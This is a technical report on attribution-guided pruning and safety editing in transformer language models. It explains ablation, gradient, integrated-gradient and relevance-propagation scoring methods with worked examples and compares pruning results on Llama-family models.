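# Attribution-guided pruning and safety editing in transformers: locating a behaviour and testing the result causally

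## Scoring and removing parts of a transformer: the background

Attribution-guided pruning shrinks or alters a neural network by estimating how much each part contributes to an output, then deleting parts according to that estimate. The estimate, called an attribution score, is one number per part for a chosen output on a given set of inputs. Researchers originally pruned networks to save memory and computation. They now also use the same two steps for safety editing, which changes one behaviour of a language model, such as producing toxic text or complying with dangerous requests, by deleting or retraining a few parts and leaving the rest alone.

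The networks in this report are transformers, the design used in nearly all current large language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position.

### The parts of a transformer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an output from it and adds that output to it. After each layer, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary,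 and a normalising function turns the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream is a sum, so removing one part of the transformer means leaving out one term. Later layers then receive a different total, so the effects can spread far beyond the removed part.

Each layer contains an attention sublayer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between token positions. A head has four weight matrices, known as projections:

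- The query and key projections produce a query vector and a key vector at each position. How well the query at one position matches the keys at that position and earlier ones determines how much the head draws from each.
- The value projection extracts the content that the head moves.
- The output projection turns the weighted mix of values back into a vector of the stream's size.

Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer are independent and additive. Multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the output matrix and summing the products gives exactly the layer's usual output. In many recent models, several heads share key and value projections, so Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, deletes a head by zeroing only its query and output slices, which leaves the neighbouring heads intact.

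The MLP works on each position separately. In current models it usually has three projections, called gate, up and down. The gate and up projections each map the stream vector to a longer list of values. Each gate value passes through a nonlinear function and multiplies the corresponding up value, and the down projection maps the products back to the stream. Each product, together with the weights leading into and out of it, is an MLP neuron. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats heads and MLP neurons as the same kind of object, since each adds its own vector to the stream, but the two differ greatly in number and size. One of Mishra's small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 336 heads and 250,880 MLP neurons.

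In this report, a component is any part of the model that can be scored and removed: a single weight, a row, a neuron, a head or a whole layer. Every projection computes y = Wx + b, and row i of the matrix W holds the weights for the i-th output. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set a row and its bias term to zero, which makes the corresponding output always zero. Zeroing a row in the gate or up projection turns off one MLP neuron, while zeroing a row in the down projection stops the entire MLP sublayer from contributing to one dimension of the residual stream. Eswar and colleagues use "neuron" as shorthand for a row in any of these matrices, so their neurons differ from the MLP neurons in most other work.

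### Ablation and the calibration set

Ablation is the removal of a component's contribution, and it comes in three common forms.

Zero ablation sets a component's contribution to zero. When applied to weights, it is permanent and produces an ordinary model file that needs no extra code at run time. However, the component may never produce zero in normal use. In that case, later layers can malfunction because their input is unusual, regardless of what information the component carried.

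Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a sample of inputs. Mishra scores heads this way because the later layers still receive values in their usual range.

The third form, called activation patching, replaces the component's output with its output on another input. Suppose one sentence is "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the natural next word is "Anna". In a second sentence Anna gives the book, so the natural next word is "Tom". A researcher runs the model on both, stores one head's output from the second run, and inserts it into the first. If the model's prediction shifts from "Anna" towards "Tom", that head carried some of the information about who gave the book. The swap preserves what the two sentences share. Sun and colleagues describe the reverse procedure as the standard template. In that version, the researcher starts from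 the altered input, restores one component's original activation, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers repeat the swap over many components to search for the ones behind a behaviour.

Ablating every component in turn takes a lot of compute, so most methods estimate the effect instead. Both approaches compute scores on a small set of sample inputs, called a calibration set. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use 128 passages of general web text for compression and call them reference samples. Eswar and colleagues use 128 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each for their general ranking. Mishra uses 128 worked solutions to mathematics problems that the model had answered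 correctly.

The researcher must also choose a scoring target, the output quantity whose change the score explains. The target might be the loss on all tokens, the loss on the tokens of an answer, or the difference between two logits. A component's importance is defined only for a particular target and set of inputs.

### Perplexity, refusal and over-refusal

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely options. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.48 for the unpruned Llama-2-7B,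 an open model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

An average over many tokens can hide a serious failure on a few of them. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4 on a text of 1,000 tokens, and damage to the model cuts the probability of one decisive token, such as the answer to a question, from 1/2 to 1/1024. The perplexity rises only to about 4.03. Mishra's measurements suggest that a similar problem can occur in practice. He removed 118 of the 784 heads of a 7-billion-parameter model, once according to each of two rankings, and tested both versions on grade-school mathematics. The version that scored about 20 percentage points lower had the better average loss on the reasoning text, and therefore the lower perplexity. The experiment had only three repetitions and the interval around the 20-point gap includes zero, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

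The central behaviour in safety work is refusal, in which the model declines a request, typically one for help with something harmful. Developers usually train refusal into a model with methods that adjust most of its parameters. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. A model that declined everything would refuse every harmful request but be useless, so a test of a refusal edit has to measure both refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal. Eswar and colleagues use one benchmark of requests that a model should refuse and another of harmless requests that look dangerous.

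### One score, three uses

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues describe three applications of one procedure. They score every component on each reference sample, average the scores over the samples, sort the components by average score, and set those at one end of the list to zero. The choice of samples determines what the procedure achieves.

For compression, the samples are general text, and the lowest-ranked components are removed in the hope that the smaller model will perform about as well on everything.

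To extract a circuit, the researcher uses samples of a single task, such as completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The researcher then removes low-scoring components until performance on the task starts to drop. The remaining components form the circuit, which isn't expected to do anything else well. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a circuit as the path through a model's heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour.

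An edit needs two sets of samples, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one of ordinary text. The researcher scores each component on both sets, subtracts one score from the other to get a contrastive score, and removes components that matter a good deal for the behaviour and little for ordinary text. The second set is needed because a component that helps the model produce grammatical English also scores highly on toxic sentences, and deleting it would damage all output. Edits can also add a behaviour. Eswar and colleagues, for example, delete rows to make a model refuse more.

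All three uses rest on the assumption that the score separates components that matter from those that do not. Eswar and colleagues call this the selector-faithfulness assumption, where a selector is any rule that ranks components by importance. Simple rules, such as ranking weights by size, are also selectors, and pruning relied on them for most of its history.

### Rank and remove, from 1988 to language models

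In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this exactly takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative (the next section gives the formula). They then removed the unit with the smallest estimate, retrained the network, and repeated the process.

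Mozer and Smolensky tested their measure on a toy problem in which a network uses seven features of a train to tell whether it is eastbound or westbound. Either of two pairs of features is enough. When they used the measure to trim the inputs from seven to two, one of these pairs remained in all 100 runs. Random removal would leave a sufficient pair 9.5% of the time (two of the 21 possible pairs). The researchers wanted to understand what a network had learned as well as save computation. In another toy problem, their measure distinguished the unit that handled a general rule from the unit that handled its single exception.

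A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied a similar definition to individual weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective when that weight is set to zero, this time estimating it from second derivatives. On a network of 2,578 parameters for reading handwritten digits, deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Deleting weights at random did worse still, with errors too large to plot on the same graph. With retraining, they could remove about 60% of the parameters and the network performed almost as well as before.

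They also compared the predicted damage with the actual damage. The two matched until about 30% of the parameters had been removed, then diverged, partly because the estimate added up the effects of single deletions and ignored interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included those interactions and concluded that both magnitude-based pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights.

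The founding papers defined importance as the effect of a removal, and Le Cun and colleagues checked their estimates against real removals. Later work still ranked parts by importance but dropped much of the rest of this approach. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) describes how the field turned to deleting weights quickly to shrink networks and improve generalisation, and largely forgot Mozer and Smolensky's interest in what units represent. That interest has since returned with the search for circuits, which *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) traces back to these same pruning scores.

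Large language models strengthened the preference for criteria that take little compute. Retraining billions of weights after every cut takes a lot of it, so many methods now prune once and stop. Magnitude and activation criteria both score weights without using the model's output. Magnitude, the absolute size of a weight, takes the least compute and requires no data. Activation criteria require some data. Wanda, a widely used one, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input that reaches it.

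Magnitude pruning and Wanda still give very different results. When Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights in every row of Llama-3-8B's weight matrices, perplexity rose from 6.13 to 206.82 with magnitude pruning and to 9.86 with Wanda. They explain that magnitude pruning fails because a neuron with large weights may remain inactive. Mozer and Smolensky made much the same objection in 1988, adding that the effects of large weights can cancel out and that a unit with constant output could be replaced by a constant.

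Two checks became customary for deciding whether a ranking was any good. One was the perplexity of the pruned model. The other was rank stability: compute the scores again on different calibration samples and see whether the order holds. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The check has some sense to it, because an order that changes with every new sample is mostly noise. Repeatability alone proves very little, however. A magnitude ranking does not depend on the calibration set, so it repeats perfectly by construction, and it still ruined Llama-3-8B. (Eswar and colleagues found the same dissociation in activation-based selectors, as a later section describes.)

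Neither check establishes whether the top-ranked components cause anything. This may not matter much for compression, where the user wants a small model that works and can test it on the tasks at hand. Eswar and colleagues point out that even a poor selector can reach a perplexity target if further training repairs the damage. Causation matters more for circuits and edits, which involve claims about particular components. If someone deletes 100 high-scoring neurons and the model produces less toxic text, those neurons may have been the source of the toxicity, or deleting any 100 neurons from the same layers might have had the same effect. Only by also deleting 100 randomly chosen neurons from those layers, in a separate test, can one distinguish these explanations.

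## How importance scores are computed

The most direct way to score a component is to remove it alone, run the model again and record how much the output changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure leave-one-out and compares faster scores with it. Leave-one-out takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for every component on every input. Mishra's 1.5-billion-parameter model has 251,216 heads and MLP neurons, so scoring them all on 128 samples would take about 32 million forward passes. Scoring each weight separately would take roughly 6,000 times as many.

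Every score below replaces those runs with an estimate. Magnitude uses only the weight, and Wanda also uses the input that reaches the weight. The others also account for the path from the component to the output.

### Magnitude and Wanda

Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that connects input j of a projection to output i. Its magnitude score is |wᵢⱼ|. To score a whole row, Eswar and colleagues average the absolute values of its weights.

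Wanda scores the same weight as

|wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all calibration tokens. Collecting these norms takes one forward pass per calibration sample. In Eswar and colleagues' version for rows, the score of row i is the sum over j of |wᵢⱼ| times the root mean square of xⱼ.

Weight magnitude alone can misrank a unit's inputs. Suppose a unit has weights 4, 1 and −1 and inputs 0.1, 3 and 3, so its output is 0.4 + 3 − 3 = 0.4. Removing the first input changes the output by 0.4, while removing the second or third changes it by 3, to −2.6 or 3.4 respectively. Magnitude scores the first input four times as high as either of the others. Wanda's products are 0.4, 3 and 3, which match the sizes of the changes.

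Removing the second and third inputs together leaves the output at 0.4, because their effects cancel. A list with one number per component cannot record that the two inputs with the largest individual effects can be removed together without changing the output. The cancellation also depends on the sample. If the third input falls to 1, the output is 2.4, and removing the same pair lowers it to 0.4.

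SparseGPT, another pruning method, uses a score that accounts for some relations between inputs. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the score as wᵢⱼ² divided by the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. The matrix X holds the projection's inputs, with one row per token, and the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The diagonal entry is large when the other inputs predict input j well. A weight on such an input gets a lower score because the remaining weights can be adjusted to take over its role. This method applies Hassibi and Stork's idea to one projection at a time.

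None of the three scores accounts for how the rest of the model uses the projection's output. If every later weight that multiplies a row's output is zero, removing that row does not change the model's output, even if the row's weights and inputs are large.

### The first-order Taylor score

Derivatives bring in the rest of the network. Let L be the scoring target, for instance the loss. Removing a weight changes it from w to 0, a step of −w, and the simplest estimate of the effect multiplies this step by the slope of L:

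L(without w) − L(with w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The estimate keeps only the first term of a Taylor series. Li and colleagues use its absolute value, |w · ∂L/∂w|, as a pruning criterion called SNIP. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all weights.

Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 estimate has the same form. They multiplied each unit's output a by a coefficient α, which is 1 when the unit is intact and 0 when it is removed, and used −∂E/∂α at α = 1 as its importance score, where E is the error. By the chain rule, this equals −a · ∂E/∂a, the negative of gradient times activation.

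At a single token, the Taylor score equals Wanda's score times the sensitivity of the target to output i. The gradient is ∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = xⱼ · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of L with respect to output i, so the Taylor score is |wᵢⱼ xⱼ gᵢ|, while Wanda's is |wᵢⱼ xⱼ|. All weights in a row share the same gᵢ, so the two scores rank them identically, but they can disagree between rows. Over many tokens they can also disagree within a row, because the gradient sums signed products that may cancel, while Wanda's norm sums squares.

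Gradient times input is exact when the target is linear in the component, but it can fail completely when the target is nonlinear. For example, the function min(1, x) rises with x up to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 3 its gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives 3 × 0 = 0, even though setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Activation functions and attention have similar flat regions, so a component that pushes one of them far into such a region can matter a great deal and still score close to zero.

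### Attribution patching

The same approximation works for swapping an activation instead of deleting it. If a is a component's original activation and a′ the one swapped in, attribution patching estimates the effect as

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

with the gradient taken on the original run. For a component that outputs a vector, the product is a dot product. Setting a′ to zero gives gradient times activation again. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, note that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component, whereas activation patching takes a further forward pass for each. They apply the estimate to the connections between components, a use that belongs to circuit extraction.

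Attribution patching's estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared them with the measured effects of swapping activations and found R² = 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The fitted slope suggested that attribution patching overstated effects roughly twofold. For the worst outliers, the researchers plotted the target as they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other. The curve flattened, so a straight line with the starting slope overshot the end point.

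The direction of the swap affects the estimate for the same reason. For min(1, x), the estimated change from 3 to 0 is 0, because the slope at 3 is 0, while the estimated change from 0 to 3 is 3, because the slope at 0 is 1. The true change has magnitude 1 in both directions.

Some targets make the gradient zero for every component. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predicted probability distribution is from the original model's. It can't be negative and equals zero before any patch, so the original model is at its minimum, where all first derivatives are zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this problem by using task-specific targets such as a difference of logits.

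The approximation's accuracy also varies between models, so checking it on one model is weak evidence about another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares both kinds of patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured layer effects correlate at 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching increasingly underestimates the effects in later layers. It also predicts a larger positive effect for changes to direction words than for any other change, but the measured effect is negative.

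### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) repairs the flat-region failure by averaging the slope over a whole path. The path runs from a baseline value a₀ to the actual value a:

IG = (a − a₀) · ∫₀¹ L′(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) dt

Here L′ is the derivative of the target with respect to the component. If the target is min(1, x), with x = 3 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 on the rest, so the average slope is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in x gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the effect of removing the component by setting x to 0.

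Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 16 steps, each taken at the middle of an equal interval, five fall in the first third and the result is 3 × 5/16, or about 0.94. Eswar and colleagues use 16 steps, which means 16 forward and backward passes per sample and 2,048 for a calibration set of 128 samples. The calculation is done only once per model, and they report that the whole calibration takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for models of up to 12 billion parameters.

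The baseline has to match the intended removal, such as zero for zero ablation or the component's average for mean ablation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves integrated gradients (IG) out of its comparison partly because IG requires choosing settings like the baseline. In computer vision, the baseline and the sampling have strongly affected the quality of IG's scores, and users ordinarily have no correct scores to tune these settings against.

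IG scores also add up to the total change in the output when all inputs move together from the baseline. This matters for pruning because an input's share of that total can differ from the effect of removing it alone. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4 is 24, and removing any one factor reduces it by 24, to 0. IG from zero gives each factor a score of 8. Gradient times input gives each factor 24, which matches the removal effect exactly because the product is linear in each factor. IG is therefore worse than a single gradient at predicting the effect of removing one factor from a product, though it is better in a flat region.

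You et al. found almost no correlation between IG and leave-one-out scores for the input tokens of BERT, an older and smaller language model. The average correlation was −0.05 on sentences from film reviews and 0.00 on full reviews. For leave-one-out, they removed a token by masking it out of attention, whereas IG's path ends at a baseline vector. This difference may explain part of the mismatch.

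### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output value to be explained and divides it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until every component has a share, called its relevance. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied the method to the attention heads of a transformer, after it had been used to score pixels in image classifiers.

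In a linear layer, each output hands its relevance back to the inputs in proportion to the terms that produced it:

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ [wᵢⱼxⱼ / (yᵢ + ε)] · R(yᵢ)

The small number ε has the same sign as yᵢ and prevents division by zero. Each term of the sum passes along one connection, so Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues can score individual weights as well as neurons and heads from one forward and one backward pass.

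The shares in a layer add up to the relevance that came in, apart from what ε and any bias terms absorb. This property is called conservation. If the three-input unit from above has relevance 0.4, equal to its output, its inputs receive 0.4, 3 and −3. These shares add up to 0.4, but two of them are much larger in magnitude than the total. When large shares have opposite signs, removing one component may have a very different effect from removing both.

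LRP is a close relative of gradient times activation. Write the relevance of an activation a as a · ρ(a). Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, call ρ the propagation coefficient. Putting this into the linear rule, with ε set to zero, gives

ρ(xⱼ) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · ρ(yᵢ)

An ordinary backward pass carries gradients through a linear layer by exactly this formula. The two methods differ only where the network is nonlinear.

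At an activation function σ, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. For an input z, this means multiplying the coefficient by σ(z)/z, whereas a gradient calculation would multiply it by the local slope σ′(z). The ratio σ(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, σ(z)) on the curve. For min(1, x) at x = 3, the ratio is 1/3, so the relevance of the input is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This matches the result from IG's path calculation, but LRP computes it in a single backward pass.

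Programmers implement LRP by leaving the forward pass unchanged and holding certain quantities constant in the backward pass. For instance, the common activation function GELU computes x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Holding Φ(x) constant turns the function into multiplication by a fixed number, so the usual gradient routine returns the LRP coefficient.

### Softmax, products and normalisation

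Attention requires further rules. The softmax function turns a head's raw query–key scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and these weights multiply the values. An earlier version of LRP, which You and colleagues call CP-LRP, holds the attention weights constant and sends all relevance back through the values, so queries and keys receive none. Ranking rows by this version would put every query and key row at the bottom, whatever those rows do, so it is a poor basis for pruning them.

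*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends the propagation to every step of attention. It gives each of the two factors in a product half of the relevance, and treats the gate and up values in an MLP the same way. Where attention weights multiply values, the output is a sum of many products, so the rule first divides relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each share equally between the weight and the value.

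For softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the AttnLRP rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Arras and colleagues point out that this amounts to gradient times input for the softmax step. It doesn't conserve relevance between the inputs and outputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax outputs 1/N for each of N inputs even when all the inputs are zero. They treat this default output as a hidden bias that absorbs the missing relevance.

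However, using a local gradient brings back the flat-region problem. For example, if a head has raw scores of 8 and 0 for two tokens, the first token gets an attention weight of 0.9997. If the relevance of that weight equals its value and the other weight has no relevance, the rule assigns the first token's raw score a relevance of only about 0.003, even though setting that score to zero would cut the attention weight to 0.5.

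Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They rescale the stream vector to a standard size before each sublayer, so doubling the vector leaves their output almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over the vector, is therefore about zero, and nearly all relevance would be lost there. LRP implementations avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant. In RMSNorm, the version used in most current language models, each output is then a fixed multiple of its own input, and relevance passes through unchanged. AttnLRP derives the same rule by decomposing RMSNorm without a bias term, which is appropriate because RMSNorm outputs zero when its input is zero.

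You et al. raise two objections to AttnLRP. One is that its scores for a product depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. For x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12 if a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. You et al. also built two small attention networks without softmax, with the same weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. This test can't be run directly on standard attention, which has a softmax between its multiplications, so it is still unclear how much the problem affects real transformers.

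They also object to the softmax rule. On the film-review sentences, AttnLRP's token scores in BERT had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. Most of the gain came from skipping softmax in the middle and later layers. On full reviews the two methods hardly differed, at 0.25 and 0.26.

However, agreement with single removals may be the wrong standard for pruning. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. On full reviews the gap was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. Ranking tokens by the exact effect of removing each one alone therefore gave a worse order for removing many tokens than either estimate did. Interactions like the cancelling pair above are one possible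 reason. All these tests were on tokens in BERT, and the results may not carry over to rows or heads in a large language model.

AttnLRP and related methods also take more work to set up than a plain gradient, because someone has to write a rule for each type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues that the number of layer types is unlimited, and instead defines rules for elementary operations, which software can combine into a rule for any layer.

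### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) combines LRP with attribution patching. Jafari and colleagues keep the difference between two activations and put the LRP coefficient in place of the gradient:

(a′ − a) · ρ(a)

The calculation still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the coefficient as an ordinary gradient computed through a replacement model that has the same forward pass as the original model but a modified backward pass.

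Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They built 100 pairs of prompts, swapped the two names within each pair, and used the difference between the two names' logits as the target. They measured how closely attribution patching and RelP matched the effects of real swaps in the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching followed by that for RelP, rounded to two decimals.

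| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
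| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

RelP was closer in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were large for MLP outputs and the residual stream and mostly small for attention outputs. This fits the method, because the researchers changed the backward pass at activation functions, normalisation layers and gated products but added no special rule for attention. It also fits an explanation they cite for attribution patching's failures in the residual stream, which is that activations there are large and go next into a normalisation layer.

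The correlations are weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, at between 0.55 and 0.62. Safety edits usually target models of this size or larger, so the near-perfect correlations for GPT-2 are a poor guide to what to expect in practice. The evidence also comes from a single task with one-word answers. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from IG with 10 steps, using a fraction of the computation.

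The LRP coefficient does not improve every estimate. Changing x from 3 to 2 leaves min(1, x) unchanged, and attribution patching correctly gives 0. RelP multiplies the difference of −1 by the coefficient 1/3 and predicts a fall of 0.33. The coefficient is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the function, so it is better suited to estimating the effect of removing an activation than of swapping between two values where the function is flat.

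### Target, sign and averaging

Each of these formulas leaves several decisions to the researcher, and they can change a ranking as much as the choice of formula.

The choice of target determines what the score measures. If a component adds 2 to the logits of both "Anna" and "Tom", it scores highly when the target is the logit of "Anna" but scores zero when the target is the difference between the two logits. Li and colleagues compute the loss only on the response tokens, given the prompt. Wanda has no target, so they restrict it in a similar way by collecting activations only from the response tokens. When the responses are refusals, the scores then reflect how the model writes a refusal more than how the request is worded.

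The sign of a score shows whether a component raises or lowers the target. In the three-input unit, the signed contributions to the output are 0.4, 3 and −3. Deleting the input with the lowest signed score removes the third input and raises the output from 0.4 to 3.4. Deleting the input with the smallest absolute score removes the first input and lowers the output to 0. Absolute scores are safer for preserving the model's behaviour, but shifting a behaviour in one direction requires the sign.

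Averaging signed scores across samples can cancel out a component's effects. A component that contributes +2 on half the samples and −2 on the other half has a signed average of 0 but an average absolute value of 2. Syed and colleagues and Li and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, while Jafari and colleagues average signed effects. Taking absolute values first also matters when the target is the training loss. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient over the training data is zero for every weight, so signed first-order Taylor scores would average to zero. Le Cun, Denker and Solla dropped the first-order term for this reason and used second derivatives.

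Even an average of absolute values favours frequent effects over rare ones. A component that changes the loss by 5 on one sample in 128 and has no effect on the rest scores about 0.04, so it ranks below one that changes the loss by 0.1 on every sample. Components that matter only for dangerous requests can therefore rank low on a calibration set of encyclopaedia text.

Scoring a larger component also requires a way to combine the scores of its parts. Jafari and colleagues sum signed scores over the dimensions of a vector, so opposite effects cancel, whereas Eswar and colleagues combine absolute values in their magnitude and Wanda scores for rows.

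### Ranking within a row, within a layer or across the model

The last choice is which components are ranked together. A researcher can remove the lowest-scoring fraction of weights in each row, in each layer, or in the whole model.

Suppose one row of weights has scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4, another has scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and we want to remove half of the eight weights. Ranking within rows removes the two lowest-scoring weights from each row, while global ranking removes the entire second row. Global ranking is better if the scores are in a common unit, because it removes the weights whose loss does the least damage. But if the second row's scores are low only because its inputs are on a smaller scale, global ranking removes a row that the model may need.

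Taylor scores, attribution patching, IG and LRP all estimate effects on, or shares of, one final output, so their scores have a common unit in principle. Magnitude and Wanda scores don't estimate either quantity. Wanda leaves out the factor gᵢ, which does no harm when comparing weights within a row at any one token but can matter a great deal when comparing weights between rows. This is a good reason to use Wanda row by row, as Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did in the comparison described earlier.

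Eswar and colleagues rank whole rows, so they can't compare weights within a row. They pool the rows of all attention and MLP projections into one global list, leaving out only the embedding and the final output matrix, whose rows correspond to vocabulary tokens. Wanda is at a disadvantage in this list because it lacks gᵢ and because its row score is a sum, which grows with the length of the row. In Llama-3.1-8B, a row has 14,336 weights in the down projection but only 4,096 in the gate projection. Their results for Wanda, reported in a later section, therefore reflect this adaptation more than the original criterion.

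Global ranking also determines how many components each layer loses. Two selectors can remove the same total number of components but take them from very different depths, and pruning some layers does much more damage than pruning others. A random control for a globally ranked edit therefore has to be layer-matched, meaning that it removes as many components from each layer as the edit does.

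## Pruning a model by attribution

To prune a model using attribution scores, a researcher first chooses the type of unit to remove, a calibration set, a scoring target and a sparsity, which is the fraction of units to remove. The researcher then scores every unit, sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero, and measures perplexity and task accuracy on text that was not used for scoring.

The unit removed determines how much memory and computation pruning saves in practice. Removing single weights, called unstructured pruning, usually does the least damage at a given sparsity because the cuts can fall anywhere in a matrix. But the matrix keeps its size, and ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole rows, neurons or heads, which leaves smaller matrices that need no special hardware. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps two weights in every group of four,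 a pattern that graphics processors can exploit.

Pruning methods differ in how much calibration text they need. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that models pruned with SliceGPT, a structured method, improved sharply as the calibration set grew from 128 to 512 examples and levelled off beyond 1,024. ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, selected the same layers regardless of the dataset.

The choice of sparsity matters when comparing rankings because accuracy often drops suddenly as sparsity increases. Mishra found that his models' accuracy on mathematics stayed near its original level as he removed heads, then dropped steeply. Two rankings can look equally good before the drop and equally useless after it, so for each model he first found the number of heads whose removal halves its accuracy, then compared rankings at that point.

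### Attribution against Wanda on general text

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues included LRP in the comparison of magnitude and Wanda described earlier, in which they removed half the weights in every row. They tested three models without retraining. For calibration, they drew three separate sets of 128 samples, each 2,048 tokens long, from C4, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the results. Each cell in the table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, followed by average percentage accuracy on seven tasks with two or four answer options each.

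| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 / 48.7 | 24.42 / 41.4 | 11.52 / 45.5 | 11.85 / 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 / 59.7 | 16.13 / 51.3 | 6.94 / 55.9 | 7.14 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 / 63.9 | 206.82 / 38.8 | 9.86 / 57.1 | 9.82 / 55.2 |

Both methods do far better than magnitude pruning, which scores 38.8% on Llama-3-8B, close to the 36% that guessing would average on these tasks. Wanda and LRP differ only slightly, but Wanda is ahead on five of the six figures. The exception is perplexity on Llama-3-8B, where the gap of 0.04 is within the error.

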